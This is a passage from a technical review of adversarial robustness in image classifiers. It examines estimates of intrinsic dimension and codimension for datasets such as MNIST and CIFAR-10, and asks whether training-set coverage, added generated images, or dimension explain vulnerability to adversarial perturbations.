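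Sets of photographs with a known dimension allow a more direct check. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) uses 698 pictures of a sculpted face that differ only in two coordinates of camera position and one of lighting, so the dimension should be 3. TwoNN gave 3.5, maximum likelihood 4.3, local PCA 10, and a variant of local PCA that adjusts for curvature 26. On 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, the same four methods gave 13, 9, 15 and 85, while Stanczuk and colleagues' diffusion estimate for that digit is 66.

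### Too few samples

Neighbour distances work reasonably well on the sculpted face because three dimensions are few. Pope and colleagues tested higher dimensions with BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture. They fixed most of the numbers and varied the rest, so k could be at most the number of free inputs. With 10,000 generated pictures of dogs and m = 20, maximum likelihood gave these estimates:

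| Free inputs | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated dimension | 2.2 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 31.3 |

The estimate is too high for small dimensions and levels off near 32 for large ones. This leveling off may be partly because some of the 128 inputs have little effect on the image. But Stanczuk and colleagues also found underestimation with synthetic images of blurred blobs that had exactly 100 degrees of freedom. Maximum likelihood gave 35 to 40 and local PCA gave 18, while their diffusion method gave 98. Real photographs with an estimated dimension of about 30 could therefore have a true dimension several times higher.

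The stall occurs because even a point's nearest neighbours are far away in high dimensions. In a square with 50,000 evenly spread points, a smaller square that holds 20 of them has sides 2% as long. In a 25-dimensional cube with as many points, the smaller cube has sides 73% as long. A ball large enough to hold 20 neighbours therefore reaches the edges and bends of the manifold, where the number of points grows more slowly than the formula requires as the radius increases.

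*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* therefore treats TwoNN estimates as lower bounds unless the number of samples grows exponentially with k. Its estimates for single CIFAR-10 classes are about 20, including 23 for trucks. Haldar and colleagues obtained 29 for trucks with the same estimator. TwoNN usually underestimates high dimensions, but the lower bound is not guaranteed, since the estimate for the sculpted face was slightly too high.

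Diffusion models do not automatically avoid this shortage of samples. Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation*, show what FLIPD would compute if a diffusion model fitted its n training points exactly. The estimate at x would be

k̂(x) = Σ wᵢ‖xᵢ − x‖² / σ²

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and fall off with distance from x as a Gaussian of width σ. This is again a calculation from distances to training points. It works because a k-dimensional Gaussian has an average squared distance of kσ² from its centre.

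Seo and colleagues also bound the error. Curvature and uneven density shift FLIPD's target value from k by an amount of order σ², so a smaller σ reduces this bias. But the squared error from estimating that target with n samples is of order 1/(nσ^k), so halving σ without losing precision takes 2^k times as many samples, the same factor as halving the covering radius. Over the range of noise levels in their theorem, no estimator based only on the samples can improve on this rate in the worst case.

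A trained network can still do better on particular data if its architecture favours the right kind of smoothness. Stanczuk and colleagues credit such built-in preferences for their method's accuracy in high dimensions. But the estimate then depends on the network. Kamkari and colleagues got their MNIST value of 130 from a fully connected network. When they switched to UNets, the convolutional networks that most image diffusion models use, their automatic method for choosing the noise level no longer gave sensible estimates. They still found FLIPD useful for ranking images by complexity, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between its estimates and compressed file size on CIFAR-10.

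### Noise and scale

Random noise raises neighbour estimates. In a high-dimensional space, independent noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, which brings the ratios closer to 1. Suppose the median TwoNN ratio is 1.028, which corresponds to k = 25, and noise adds 20% of the nearest neighbour's squared distance to both squared distances. The ratio falls to 1.023, and the estimate rises to 30.

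The estimated dimension rises far too little when the added noise has many dimensions. Pope and colleagues added noise with 2,560 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10, so the true dimension was at least 2,560 and the codimension at most 512. Maximum likelihood with m = 5 estimated the dimension as 197, which implies a codimension of 2,875.

Camera sensors add some noise to every pixel, so real photographs, strictly speaking, fill all d dimensions and have a codimension of zero. An intrinsic dimension below d therefore makes sense only if one ignores variation smaller than some chosen scale.

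Kamkari and colleagues demonstrate this with a ten-dimensional Gaussian cloud whose standard deviation is 0.01 in three directions, 1 in three others and about 32 in the remaining four. FLIPD's estimate first levels off at 7, after the noise has swamped the three narrowest directions. At a noise level of about 6, the estimate is 4. Both estimates are correct at their own scale. Similarly, a thin ring-shaped tube is a surface (k = 2) up close but looks like a circle (k = 1) from a distance.

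The natural scale for adversarial examples is the perturbation budget. Two CIFAR-10 images at an L2 distance of 0.5, the usual budget, differ by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps in a typical colour value. Different photographs are rarely that close, so neighbour distances measure much coarser variation than an attack uses. The data may well have more tangent directions at the attack's scale than estimates based on neighbour distances suggest.

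The participation ratio has a related limitation, because it measures how many directions hold most of the variance, not the intrinsic dimension. It is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances that PCA finds in the whole dataset. If one direction has variance 1 and nine others have variance 0.01, the participation ratio is 1.2, although the data vary in all ten. A circle has a participation ratio of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* obtains a participation ratio of about 10 for natural CIFAR-10 classes, which is not a measurement of their intrinsic dimension.

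### Pieces with different dimensions

A single estimate for a dataset can also hide differences between its parts. Stanczuk and colleagues estimated dimension at individual points in a mixture of a 10-dimensional sphere and a 30-dimensional one, and obtained estimates of 10 and 31. On MNIST, their estimates ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) uses a similar diffusion-based method to sort the points of such a mixture into components. The paper reports that this method is more robust to noise than local PCA or maximum likelihood and competitive with them on noiseless data.

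For CIFAR-10, Haldar and colleagues report maximum-likelihood dimension estimates of 18.3 for aeroplanes, 21.2 for cars, 19.8 for ships and 24.4 for trucks. Their estimate for the whole dataset is 27.7, higher than all four. This may be partly because some of the other six classes have higher dimensions. Sample size may also contribute, because each class has only a tenth of the images and smaller samples tend to give lower estimates. An image's nearest neighbours in the full dataset also often belong to other classes, so the full estimate may not match the dimension of any single class manifold.

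### What follows for codimension

Haldar and colleagues' three estimates of the codimension of CIFAR-10 are 3,063, 3,044 and 3,040. These differ by less than 1%, even though the largest estimate of the intrinsic dimension k is more than three times the smallest. Pope and colleagues' GeoMLE estimate of the codimension is lower, at 2,976. Their maximum-likelihood estimates for ImageNet range from 150,485 to 150,502.

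These estimates could agree and still be wrong, because they all use neighbour distances or local PCA, which can miss most of the dimensions. On MNIST, the diffusion estimates put the codimension between 632 and 718, rather than at about 771. If the neighbour estimates for CIFAR-10 were also ten times too low, k would be about 280 and the codimension about 2,800. The relative error in codimension would still be under 10%, but the claim that codimension is known to within 1% would be wrong.

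When k is this small compared with d, codimension is also almost equal to the ambient dimension. Comparing datasets by codimension is then nearly the same as comparing them by number of pixel values. A correlation between codimension and vulnerability across real datasets could therefore reflect image size, or anything else that changes with it.

### Coverage depends much more on k

An error in k that hardly affects codimension can change the number of samples that a given coverage requires by many orders of magnitude, because halving the covering radius multiplies that number by about 2^k:

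| Estimate for CIFAR-10 | k | Codimension | Increase in samples to halve the covering radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local PCA | 9 | 3,063 | 512 times |
| Maximum likelihood | 27.7 | 3,044 | 210 million times |
| TwoNN | 31.7 | 3,040 | 3.4 billion times |
| GeoMLE | 96 | 2,976 | 8 × 10^28 times |

An estimate of k is therefore a poor basis for judging whether a training set is dense enough. Measuring distances avoids the need to estimate k, because Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's condition for nearest-neighbour classifiers, δ ≤ 2(r − ε), depends only on the budget ε, the covering radius δ and the half-separation r. A finite dataset gives a one-sided bound on each of δ and r.

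Every held-out image is on the manifold, so the largest distance from a held-out image to its nearest training image is a lower bound on δ. Half the distance between any two images of different classes is an upper bound on r.

Together these bounds can refute the condition. If the closest images from different classes are 6 apart in L2, r is at most 3, and with a budget of 0.5 the condition requires δ to be at most 5. A single held-out image whose nearest training image is 5.5 away then shows that the condition fails.

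No finite dataset can confirm the condition in the same way, because the photographs that would violate it may be missing from the data. Held-out data can only bound how common such photographs are. If all of 10,000 random held-out images lie within some distance of the training set, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of new images from the same source lie farther away. The theorem, however, requires every point of the manifold to be close to a sample.

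The theorem also implies a simpler test, because a nearest-neighbour classifier would make no mistakes on clean images if the condition held. When it misclassifies a clean image, the nearest training sample belongs to another class and is therefore at least 2r away, so δ is at least 2r and the condition fails for every positive budget. Nearest-neighbour classifiers on raw pixels misclassify some MNIST test digits and a large share of CIFAR-10 test photographs. Unless wrong labels explain these errors, neither training set satisfies the condition in pixel space.

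A classifier can be robust even when the dataset fails the condition, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Distances between images can still guarantee robustness for individual test images. If a test image is at distance t from the nearest training image of its own class and u from the nearest one of any other class, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels it correctly under every perturbation smaller than (u − t)/2. This guarantee follows from the triangle inequality and does not require the data to lie on a manifold, but it applies only to nearest-neighbour classifiers.

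Tube coverage is harder to measure because it depends on the manifold's volume, but it can be judged roughly from distances between images. The balls of radius 0.5 around a test image and a training image overlap only if the two images are within 1 of each other. Two CIFAR-10 images that close differ by less than five brightness steps in a typical colour value, and few pairs other than near-duplicates are likely to be so similar. The training balls therefore probably contain none of the inputs that an attacker can reach from most test photographs. An adversarially trained network that resists attacks on those photographs must be generalising beyond its training balls.

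### Pixel distances and learned features

All of these measurements depend on the choice of distance. In pixel space, shifting a photograph slightly sideways can move it a long way, while photographs of different objects against similar backgrounds can be close together. The distance must also match the attack, so an L∞ budget requires L∞ values of δ and r. A single mislabelled near-duplicate brings the upper bound on the half-separation r close to zero, and the condition then appears to fail however good the rest of the data are. Ignoring the closest few pairs would give a more typical separation, but the theorem applies to the smallest one.

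One alternative is to measure distances between the feature vectors that a trained network computes from the images. Images of the same class usually lie closer together there, so coverage looks better. But the attacker's budget still limits changes to pixels. If the network can stretch pixel distances by a factor of up to L, a perturbation of length ε can move the features by Lε, and the covering condition becomes

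δ_features ≤ 2(r_features − Lε)

For a network with standard training, L can be large enough to make the right-hand side negative. Training also pulls apart the features of training images with different labels, so the separation between those images may overstate the separation between new ones. Coverage in feature space therefore depends on both the dataset and the network. The same dataset could have good coverage in one network's features and poor coverage in another's.

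## Do more training data, or closer training data, predict robustness?

No realistic set of photographs is likely to cover its manifold densely enough for Theorem 3 to apply. Coverage could still predict which inputs are more vulnerable and which training sets produce more vulnerable networks. If it does, test images far from the training set should be easier to attack, and adding training images should make a network more robust.

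### Distance to the training set

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tested the first prediction on adversarially trained networks. Because pixel distance is a poor guide to how alike two pictures are, they measured distance between features. They passed each test image x and all the training images through a network, took the vector h of values from a late layer, and averaged the distances to the five nearest training images:

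D(x) = (1/5) × Σ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖₂, summed over the five training images xᵢ nearest to x

They then attacked the test images that the network classified correctly, using Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. An attack succeeded if the perturbation's L∞ size was within the training budget, which was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

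On all three datasets, the success rate tended to rise with distance. The trend was similar for features from a standard network and from an adversarially trained one, and it also appeared on a dataset of German traffic signs. Zhang and colleagues call the correlation strong, but they show it only in histograms and give no coefficient.

The histograms may also miss some vulnerable images. Zhang and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' network and succeeded on 37.9% of the CIFAR-10 images it classified correctly. AutoAttack succeeds on about 49% for the same network, according to RobustBench's figures.

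Test images far from the training data may be easy to attack for reasons other than that distance. A 4 that looks like a 9 probably has unusual features, so it lies far from most training images. It also lies close to the decision boundary, which makes it easy to attack however many training images surround it. One of the paper's checks on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation, since the trend remained when distance was averaged over 1,000 neighbours instead of five. Each class has only 5,000 training images, so that average mostly measures how typical an image is rather than whether any training image is close. A better test would compare images at different distances that the network classifies with equal confidence, or add training images near some test images and check whether those test images became harder to attack.

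The comparison between datasets is even weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues estimated the K-L divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the features of training and test images. Fashion-MNIST had the lowest divergence and the lowest attack success (0.046 and 6.4%), followed by MNIST (0.119 and 9.7%) and CIFAR-10 (0.571 and 37.9%). But with only three datasets, the two orders would match by chance one time in six, and each dataset had a different attack budget. The order of Fashion-MNIST and MNIST also reverses under their other measure, average distance to the training set, which was smaller for MNIST.

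### Blind spots on MNIST

In the study's best-known experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the contrast and brightness of MNIST test images by replacing each pixel x, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, with αx + β. People can still read these digits easily, and the network classified them as accurately as the originals, but it had almost no robustness to attacks on them. Zhang and colleagues call such inputs blind spots, meaning valid images that the network classifies correctly but that adversarial training has left unprotected.

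The table gives their results for a budget that shrinks with the contrast (0.3 × α), with brightness rescaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The fourth column is the sum of the second and third.

| α, β | Background brightness | Budget | Brightest background an attacker can make | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (original) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 98.2% | 9.70% |
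| 0.9, 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 98.3% | 15.20% |
| 0.8, 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 98.4% | 52.30% |
| 0.7, 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 98.4% | 82.45% |
| 0.9, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 98.5% | 82.50% |
| 0.8, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 98.5% | 95.45% |
| 0.7, 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 98.1% | 99.95% |

Attack success rises steadily with the fourth column. The results for the full budget of 0.3 fit the same order, as do those for another MNIST network, which Wong and Kolter trained with a certified defence at a budget of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues do not point out this pattern, but it suggests a simple mechanism. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* reports that adversarially trained MNIST networks learn threshold filters, which discard any brightness below a cut-off. With black backgrounds and a budget of 0.3, a cut-off near 0.3 removes anything an attacker adds to the background.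 If the background is already slightly grey, an attacker with the same budget can raise it above the cut-off.

A threshold would also explain why accuracy hardly changed, since the grey background alone stays at or below it. It would also explain why the feature distances of images with α = 0.7 and β = 0 barely changed, although attack success rose from 9.7% to 82%, because filters that don't respond to the grey background would also keep it out of the features.

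The training set contains no digits on grey backgrounds, so these failures do reflect a gap in coverage. Feature distance cannot detect the gap because the network's features have already lost the information needed to measure it.

### More samples without more coverage

The best-known theoretical result for whole training sets is the √d bound in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The bound applies to data drawn from two Gaussian clouds, one for each label, centred at θ and −θ. The coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1, and the noise in each coordinate of the data has size σ, which can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4).

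One training sample is enough to classify new points accurately. If the weights of a linear classifier are the sample multiplied by its label, the signals in all d coordinates add up to a score of about d on the correct side. The noise partly cancels and contributes only about σ²√d.

An L∞ attacker avoids this cancellation by moving each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Since most of each weight is noise, that sum is about σd, and an ε of about 1/σ is enough to change the label. Averaging n samples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the classifier can tolerate an ε of about √n/σ. To withstand a fixed ε, it needs about ε²σ² samples, or order ε²√d when σ is of order d^(1/4).

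No learning algorithm can do much better. Any classifier learned from fewer than about ε²√d / log d samples has a robust error close to one half, no better than giving every input the same label. The proof uses the best estimate of θ from the samples. If every coordinate of that estimate is smaller than ε in magnitude, an attacker can subtract the estimate from each point of one class and add it to each point of the other. The two classes then can't be told apart using only those samples.

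Extra data improve robustness here because the average of more training points gives a better estimate of θ, even though new points remain far from all the training points. With d = 3,072 and σ = 3.7, two points of the same class are typically about 290 apart in L2, while the centres of the two classes are 111 apart. So a rise in robustness with more data is not by itself evidence for the coverage account.

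The need for extra samples also depends on the kind of data. In the same paper's second model, every coordinate is either −1 or 1. Linear classifiers again need many more samples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to −1 or 1 needs only one sample for any ε below 1, because rounding undoes the attack. MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a thresholding layer to the network greatly reduced the number of MNIST images it needed. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

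In experiments with subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a set of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers), reaching a given accuracy under attack always took more images than reaching it on clean data. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, an adversarially trained network correctly classified all the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images. The attack found no errors inside the balls around the training images, only elsewhere, so failed optimisation does not seem to explain this network's vulnerability, though it could have explained the vulnerability on PLANES.

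### Adding unlabelled and generated images

If CIFAR-10 has too few images, adding more should improve robustness. In 2019, several groups, including Carmon and colleagues, added outside images, some of them unlabelled, to adversarial training. Outside images are not always available, so later work used images generated by diffusion models trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Gowal and colleagues (2021) generated 100 million images and reached a robust accuracy of 66.11%. By early 2023, the best RobustBench entry that used outside data was barely ahead, at 66.58%.

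Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer diffusion model and reached 70.69% with 50 million generated images. They also ran a controlled comparison, which is more useful for testing coverage. They kept the network, a WideResNet called WRN-28-10, and the length of training the same and varied only the number of generated images available:

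| Generated images | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first million images added nine percentage points, and the next 49 million added just over one. The last row overstates the data used. Each run processed 20 million images in total, of which 30% were originals, so it could use at most 14 million different generated images.

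Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked about a quarter of the way through training and then fell by nine points. This is robust overfitting, in which the network keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. With 500,000 or more generated images, the overfitting disappeared.

Generated images also helped on other datasets and with other perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, Wang and colleagues reached 84.86% robust accuracy using 50 million generated images, while the best result they list without generated data is 74.50%. On SVHN, 50 million generated images raised robust accuracy from 56.83% to 64.01%.

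The quality of the generated images mattered as well as their number. Quality is usually measured by FID, which is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real ones. Wang and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 57.78% with a million images at an FID of 35.5, and 63.35% with a million at an FID of 1.8. The second result nearly matches the 63.38% that Gowal and colleagues reached on the same architecture with 100 million images from an older model. The two recipes also differ in other ways. For example, Wang and colleagues kept only the 20% of their images that a standard classifier scored highest. Still, the comparison suggests that the number of images alone is a poor guide to robustness.

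### Scaling laws and the current record

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates how far such gains can go. The researchers trained WideResNets with up to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, using almost every image only once. For images of perfect quality, with an FID of zero, their fit predicts

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

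where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the loss combines clean and attacked test images. With 316 million parameters and 100 million images, the model term is about 0.06 and the data term about 0.14. Halving the data term takes about 20 times as many images.

The constant 0.48 remains however large N and D become. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, close to the researchers' estimate for people looking at the attacked images. Another of their formulas puts the constant at 0.52, or about 87% by the same conversion. With one of the real generators they used (FID 1.76), the constant rises to about 0.56 and the limit falls to about 84%. Unlimited generated images would cover the generator's approximation of the manifold, including its errors.

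Reaching the human level by scale alone would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the runs used for the fit.

The fit also suggested that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% using the same amount of computation as Wang and colleagues' network with 267 million. The best network reached 73.71% after training on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different generated images plus the originals.

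That result was still at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reached 72.03% with 50 million generated images and a vision transformer, a different type of network.

| CIFAR-10 network, L∞ budget 8/255 | Generated images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, Gowal and colleagues (2020) | none | 57.14% |
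| WRN-70-16, Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 100 million | 66.11% |
| WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 70.69% |
| WRN-94-16, 2024 scaling-law study | 300 million | 73.71% |
| Vision transformer, Huang and colleagues | 50 million | 72.03% |

### Are these gains what coverage predicts?

The gains in robustness from extra data cannot be explained by training images lying close to every test image. Suppose a typical CIFAR-10 test image is 8 away in L2 from its nearest training image, and the intrinsic dimension k is 25. A thousandfold increase in data shortens that distance only to about 6. Shortening it to 1, where the radius-0.5 balls around the two images would begin to overlap, would take about 8^25, or 4 × 10^22, times as much data. Yet a thousandfold increase, together with longer training and a larger network, raised robust accuracy by 16 points.

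A weaker version of the coverage account fits better. A smooth function changes predictably between samples, so a network can be right well outside its training balls. The covering radius shrinks as D^(−1/k), so if the loss fell in proportion to it, the exponent in the scaling law would be 1/k, or 0.04 at k = 25. But if the network effectively interpolates linearly between samples of a smooth function, its error scales with the square of the covering radius. If the loss also scales with the square of that error, the exponent is 4/k, or 0.16 at k = 25. The measured exponent of 0.23 implies k ≈ 4 if the exponent is 1/k, and k ≈ 17 if it is 4/k.

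The second value lies within the range of published estimates for CIFAR-10, so the scaling law is compatible with smooth interpolation on a manifold of moderate dimension. This support is weak because the value depends on the assumed smoothness and the fit spans only a twentyfold range of dataset sizes. A power law could also arise for reasons unrelated to distance.

The network may also need to cover fewer dimensions than the data have. If only ten directions mattered for the label, a thousandfold increase in data would halve the covering radius along them. Huang and colleagues measured a related quantity, the number of leading principal components of its features that a trained network needs to retain 99% of its clean accuracy. A network adversarially trained without generated images needed 14, and adding generated images reduced this to 11.

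But the same paper gives a reason to doubt that fewer dimensions cause the robustness, because its new method increased both robustness and the number of feature dimensions. The method trains the classifier to resist attacks and to match features from inside a diffusion model. On a WideResNet trained without generated images, it raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. On the networks where components were counted, the number needed rose from 14 to 42.

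Less robust overfitting accounts for another part of the gain. A network that can memorise 50,000 attacked images need not classify the images between them correctly, and a larger set is harder to memorise. Wang and colleagues infer from the lower training accuracy on larger sets that some generated images are hard to classify robustly, but less memorisation would also lower training accuracy. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. If so, the generated images may not reach the blind spots where coverage is thinnest.

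Larger networks and longer training produced the rest. With 20 million generated images, lengthening training from 400 to 2,400 passes raised WRN-28-10's robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, doubling the length of training lowered the best result from 54.57% to 53.13%. The larger WRN-70-16 reached 70.69%. These gains are hard to separate, because longer training helped only when the extra data were available. Comparing published models that differ in data, network size and training length cannot show how much of the improvement came from coverage.

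### Training on Voronoi cells

If balls cover too little of the tube, one could train on larger regions instead. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replaced the ball around each training sample with its Voronoi cell. The cells fill the whole space, so together they cover the entire tube in any codimension. During training, the attack then searches the cell instead of the ball. There is no ε to choose, because each cell extends as far as the neighbouring samples allow. For each training image x, the algorithm works as follows:

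1. Find the ten nearest training images in each of the other classes. Images of the same class set no limit, since the label is the same on both sides.
2. Starting at x, take a step that increases the loss.
3. If the new point is still at least as close to x as to all the images found in step 1, keep it and take another step. Otherwise stop at the last valid point.
4. Train the network to give that point the label of x.

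Each network's score is its average accuracy over all perturbation budgets from zero to a chosen maximum, so a perfect score is 1. On PLANES, Voronoi training scored higher than training on balls at both codimensions tested, with 0.99 against 0.94 at codimension 10 and 0.92 against 0.87 at codimension 500. Both methods lost 0.07 as codimension rose, so covering the whole tube did not remove the effect of codimension.

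On MNIST, the Voronoi network matched Mądry and colleagues' network up to an L∞ budget of 0.3. At 0.4, the Voronoi network's accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 2.6% for theirs. Much of this difference probably comes from the size of the training perturbations. Mądry and colleagues trained only up to 0.3, while a Voronoi cell contains every point within half the distance to the nearest image of another class, and half that distance can exceed 0.3 on MNIST. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained for longer on balls of radius 0.4, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.76, closing more than half the gap to the Voronoi network's 0.81.

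On CIFAR-10 both methods scored 0.29, and the Voronoi network was less accurate on clean images. This may be because the Voronoi cells cover the tube completely but label it incorrectly where samples are sparse. A nearest-neighbour classifier mislabels many CIFAR-10 test photographs, and each of these lies in the cell of a training image from another class. Voronoi training can push the network towards the wrong label there.

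Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested their networks only with the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method. AutoAttack did not exist yet, so the 76.3% may be too high. The strongest CIFAR-10 results since 2023, including those of Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, all come from training on fixed-size balls.

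## Are classifiers less robust on datasets of higher dimension?

Adding training images tests coverage but does not change codimension. Comparing datasets of different dimensions can test both, because codimension and coverage lead to different predictions when only the ambient dimension d or only the intrinsic dimension k changes.

### Opposed predictions

Adding coordinates that carry no information, such as the pixels of a grey border, raises d without changing k. The codimension rises and the upper bound on tube coverage falls, but the covering radius δ and the half-separation r stay the same.

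Raising k at fixed d lowers the codimension only slightly, but the manifold becomes far harder to cover.

| Change to the data | If codimension matters | If coverage of the manifold matters | If tube coverage matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher d, same k and distances | more vulnerable | no change | more vulnerable |
| Higher k, same d | very slightly less vulnerable | much more vulnerable | much more vulnerable |
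| New pixel values, same d and k | no change | depends on δ and r | depends on the manifold's volume |

Changing k is the better test because the coverage and codimension explanations predict opposite effects. Haldar and colleagues' simulation at d = 2,000 supported the codimension explanation, but raising k also moved the classes farther apart.

With real images, d is much easier to change than k. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* reports that estimates of k for eleven image datasets barely changed across image sizes from 32 to 512 pixels per side.

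### Data that fill the space

In some theories, high dimension itself makes classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses isoperimetric inequalities, which set a minimum on how much a region grows when it expands by a distance ε in every direction. In high dimensions, even a small expansion covers almost the whole space. For example, on a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, all but about one in seven million points lie within 0.1 of any given half of the sphere.

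Pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube, where the growth is slower. If a region fills a share v of the cube, then the region and all points within an L2 distance ε of it together fill at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + √(2π) × ε)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Suppose ten classes divide the cube equally. For any one class, the other labels fill 90% of the cube, and with ε = 0.5 the formula gives 99.4%. That leaves 0.6% of the cube for safe points, while the class itself fills 10%. So at least 94% of its points are within 0.5 of a wrong label, a figure that Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, also give. The diagonal of the cube for CIFAR-10 is 55, so 0.5 is a very short distance.

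The argument requires data that spread through the cube. Shafahi and colleagues measure this with U, the highest density of a class relative to uniform noise. The safe share of a class is at most U times the safe share of the cube. If a class occupied only a cube with sides half as long, U would be 2^3072. The bound would guarantee nothing about attacks shorter than about 26 for a classifier that assigns half of the full cube to this class.

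If the data lie exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, U is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Adding slight noise to every pixel gives the manifold some volume, but so little that U is still very large. The theorem is therefore strongest at codimension zero, and Shafahi and colleagues expect highly concentrated classes to be relatively safe. This is consistent with the results on unused weights, because the theorem limits how robust even the best classifier can be, and standard training may produce a much less robust one.

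### Enlarging the digits

Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of resolution by replacing each MNIST pixel with an s × s block of identical pixels. This multiplies d by s² and leaves k unchanged. Every difference between two images now occurs s² times, so L2 distances grow by a factor of s while L∞ distances stay the same.

Their Theorem 5 shows that the best possible classifier can then withstand L2 perturbations exactly s times as long:

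1. A classifier for the large images can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for the small ones. Averaging shortens every L2 perturbation by a factor of at least s, so a small-image classifier that withstands ε gives a large-image classifier that withstands sε.
2. An attacker can enlarge any perturbation of a small image in the same way as the image, which makes it s times as long. So no large-image classifier can do better.

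Whether larger images are harder to defend therefore depends on the budget ε. When the digits grow from 28 to 56 pixels per side, they become easier to defend if ε stays at 1 and remain exactly as hard to defend if ε doubles.

Shafahi and colleagues found that, with standard training, networks for larger digit images were far easier to fool at the same L2 distances. The best possible classifier would have become more robust as the images grew, so the weakness comes from training. Codimension may not be the only cause, because the researchers changed only the fully connected layer to fit the larger images, so each convolutional filter covered a smaller part of the digit.

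Adversarial training reversed the trend. The curve of errors against ε doubled in width when the digits grew from 28 to 56 pixels, and again at 112 pixels, as Theorem 5 predicts for the best possible classifiers.

This result counts against tube coverage as a predictor. If k is about 13 and ε grows with the image, each doubling of the side length cuts the upper bound on tube coverage by a factor of about 8,000, but the adversarially trained networks kept their robustness.

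Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56×56-pixel digits (3,136 coordinates) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 coordinates). Both datasets have ten classes, and the digits have slightly higher codimension. Networks for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool under both kinds of training, so codimension cannot explain the difference.

Classifiers are less robust on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of photographs, which they think lie near higher-dimensional manifolds. Maximum-likelihood estimates of the manifold dimension k are consistent with this, at about 13 for MNIST and 28 for CIFAR-10, but local PCA gives MNIST the higher dimension. MNIST digits are also nearly black and white, which makes them easier to defend for reasons unrelated to dimension.

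### Gradients and image size

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2018) attributes the effect of resolution to how networks are initialized. A small attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the norm of the loss gradient, using the L1 norm for L∞ attacks and the L2 norm for L2 attacks.

With standard initialisation, the result is the same as for the unused weights of a linear classifier. The damage from an L∞ attack grows as √d, while the damage from an L2 attack with a fixed budget does not depend on dimension. But if the L2 budget is scaled to allow the same change per pixel, it grows as √d, and so does the damage.

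Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this rule for untrained ReLU networks of any depth, whether fully connected or convolutional. The proof doesn't depend on the data, and neither k nor the codimension appears in the result. They conclude that researchers should look for the fault in classifiers rather than in images.

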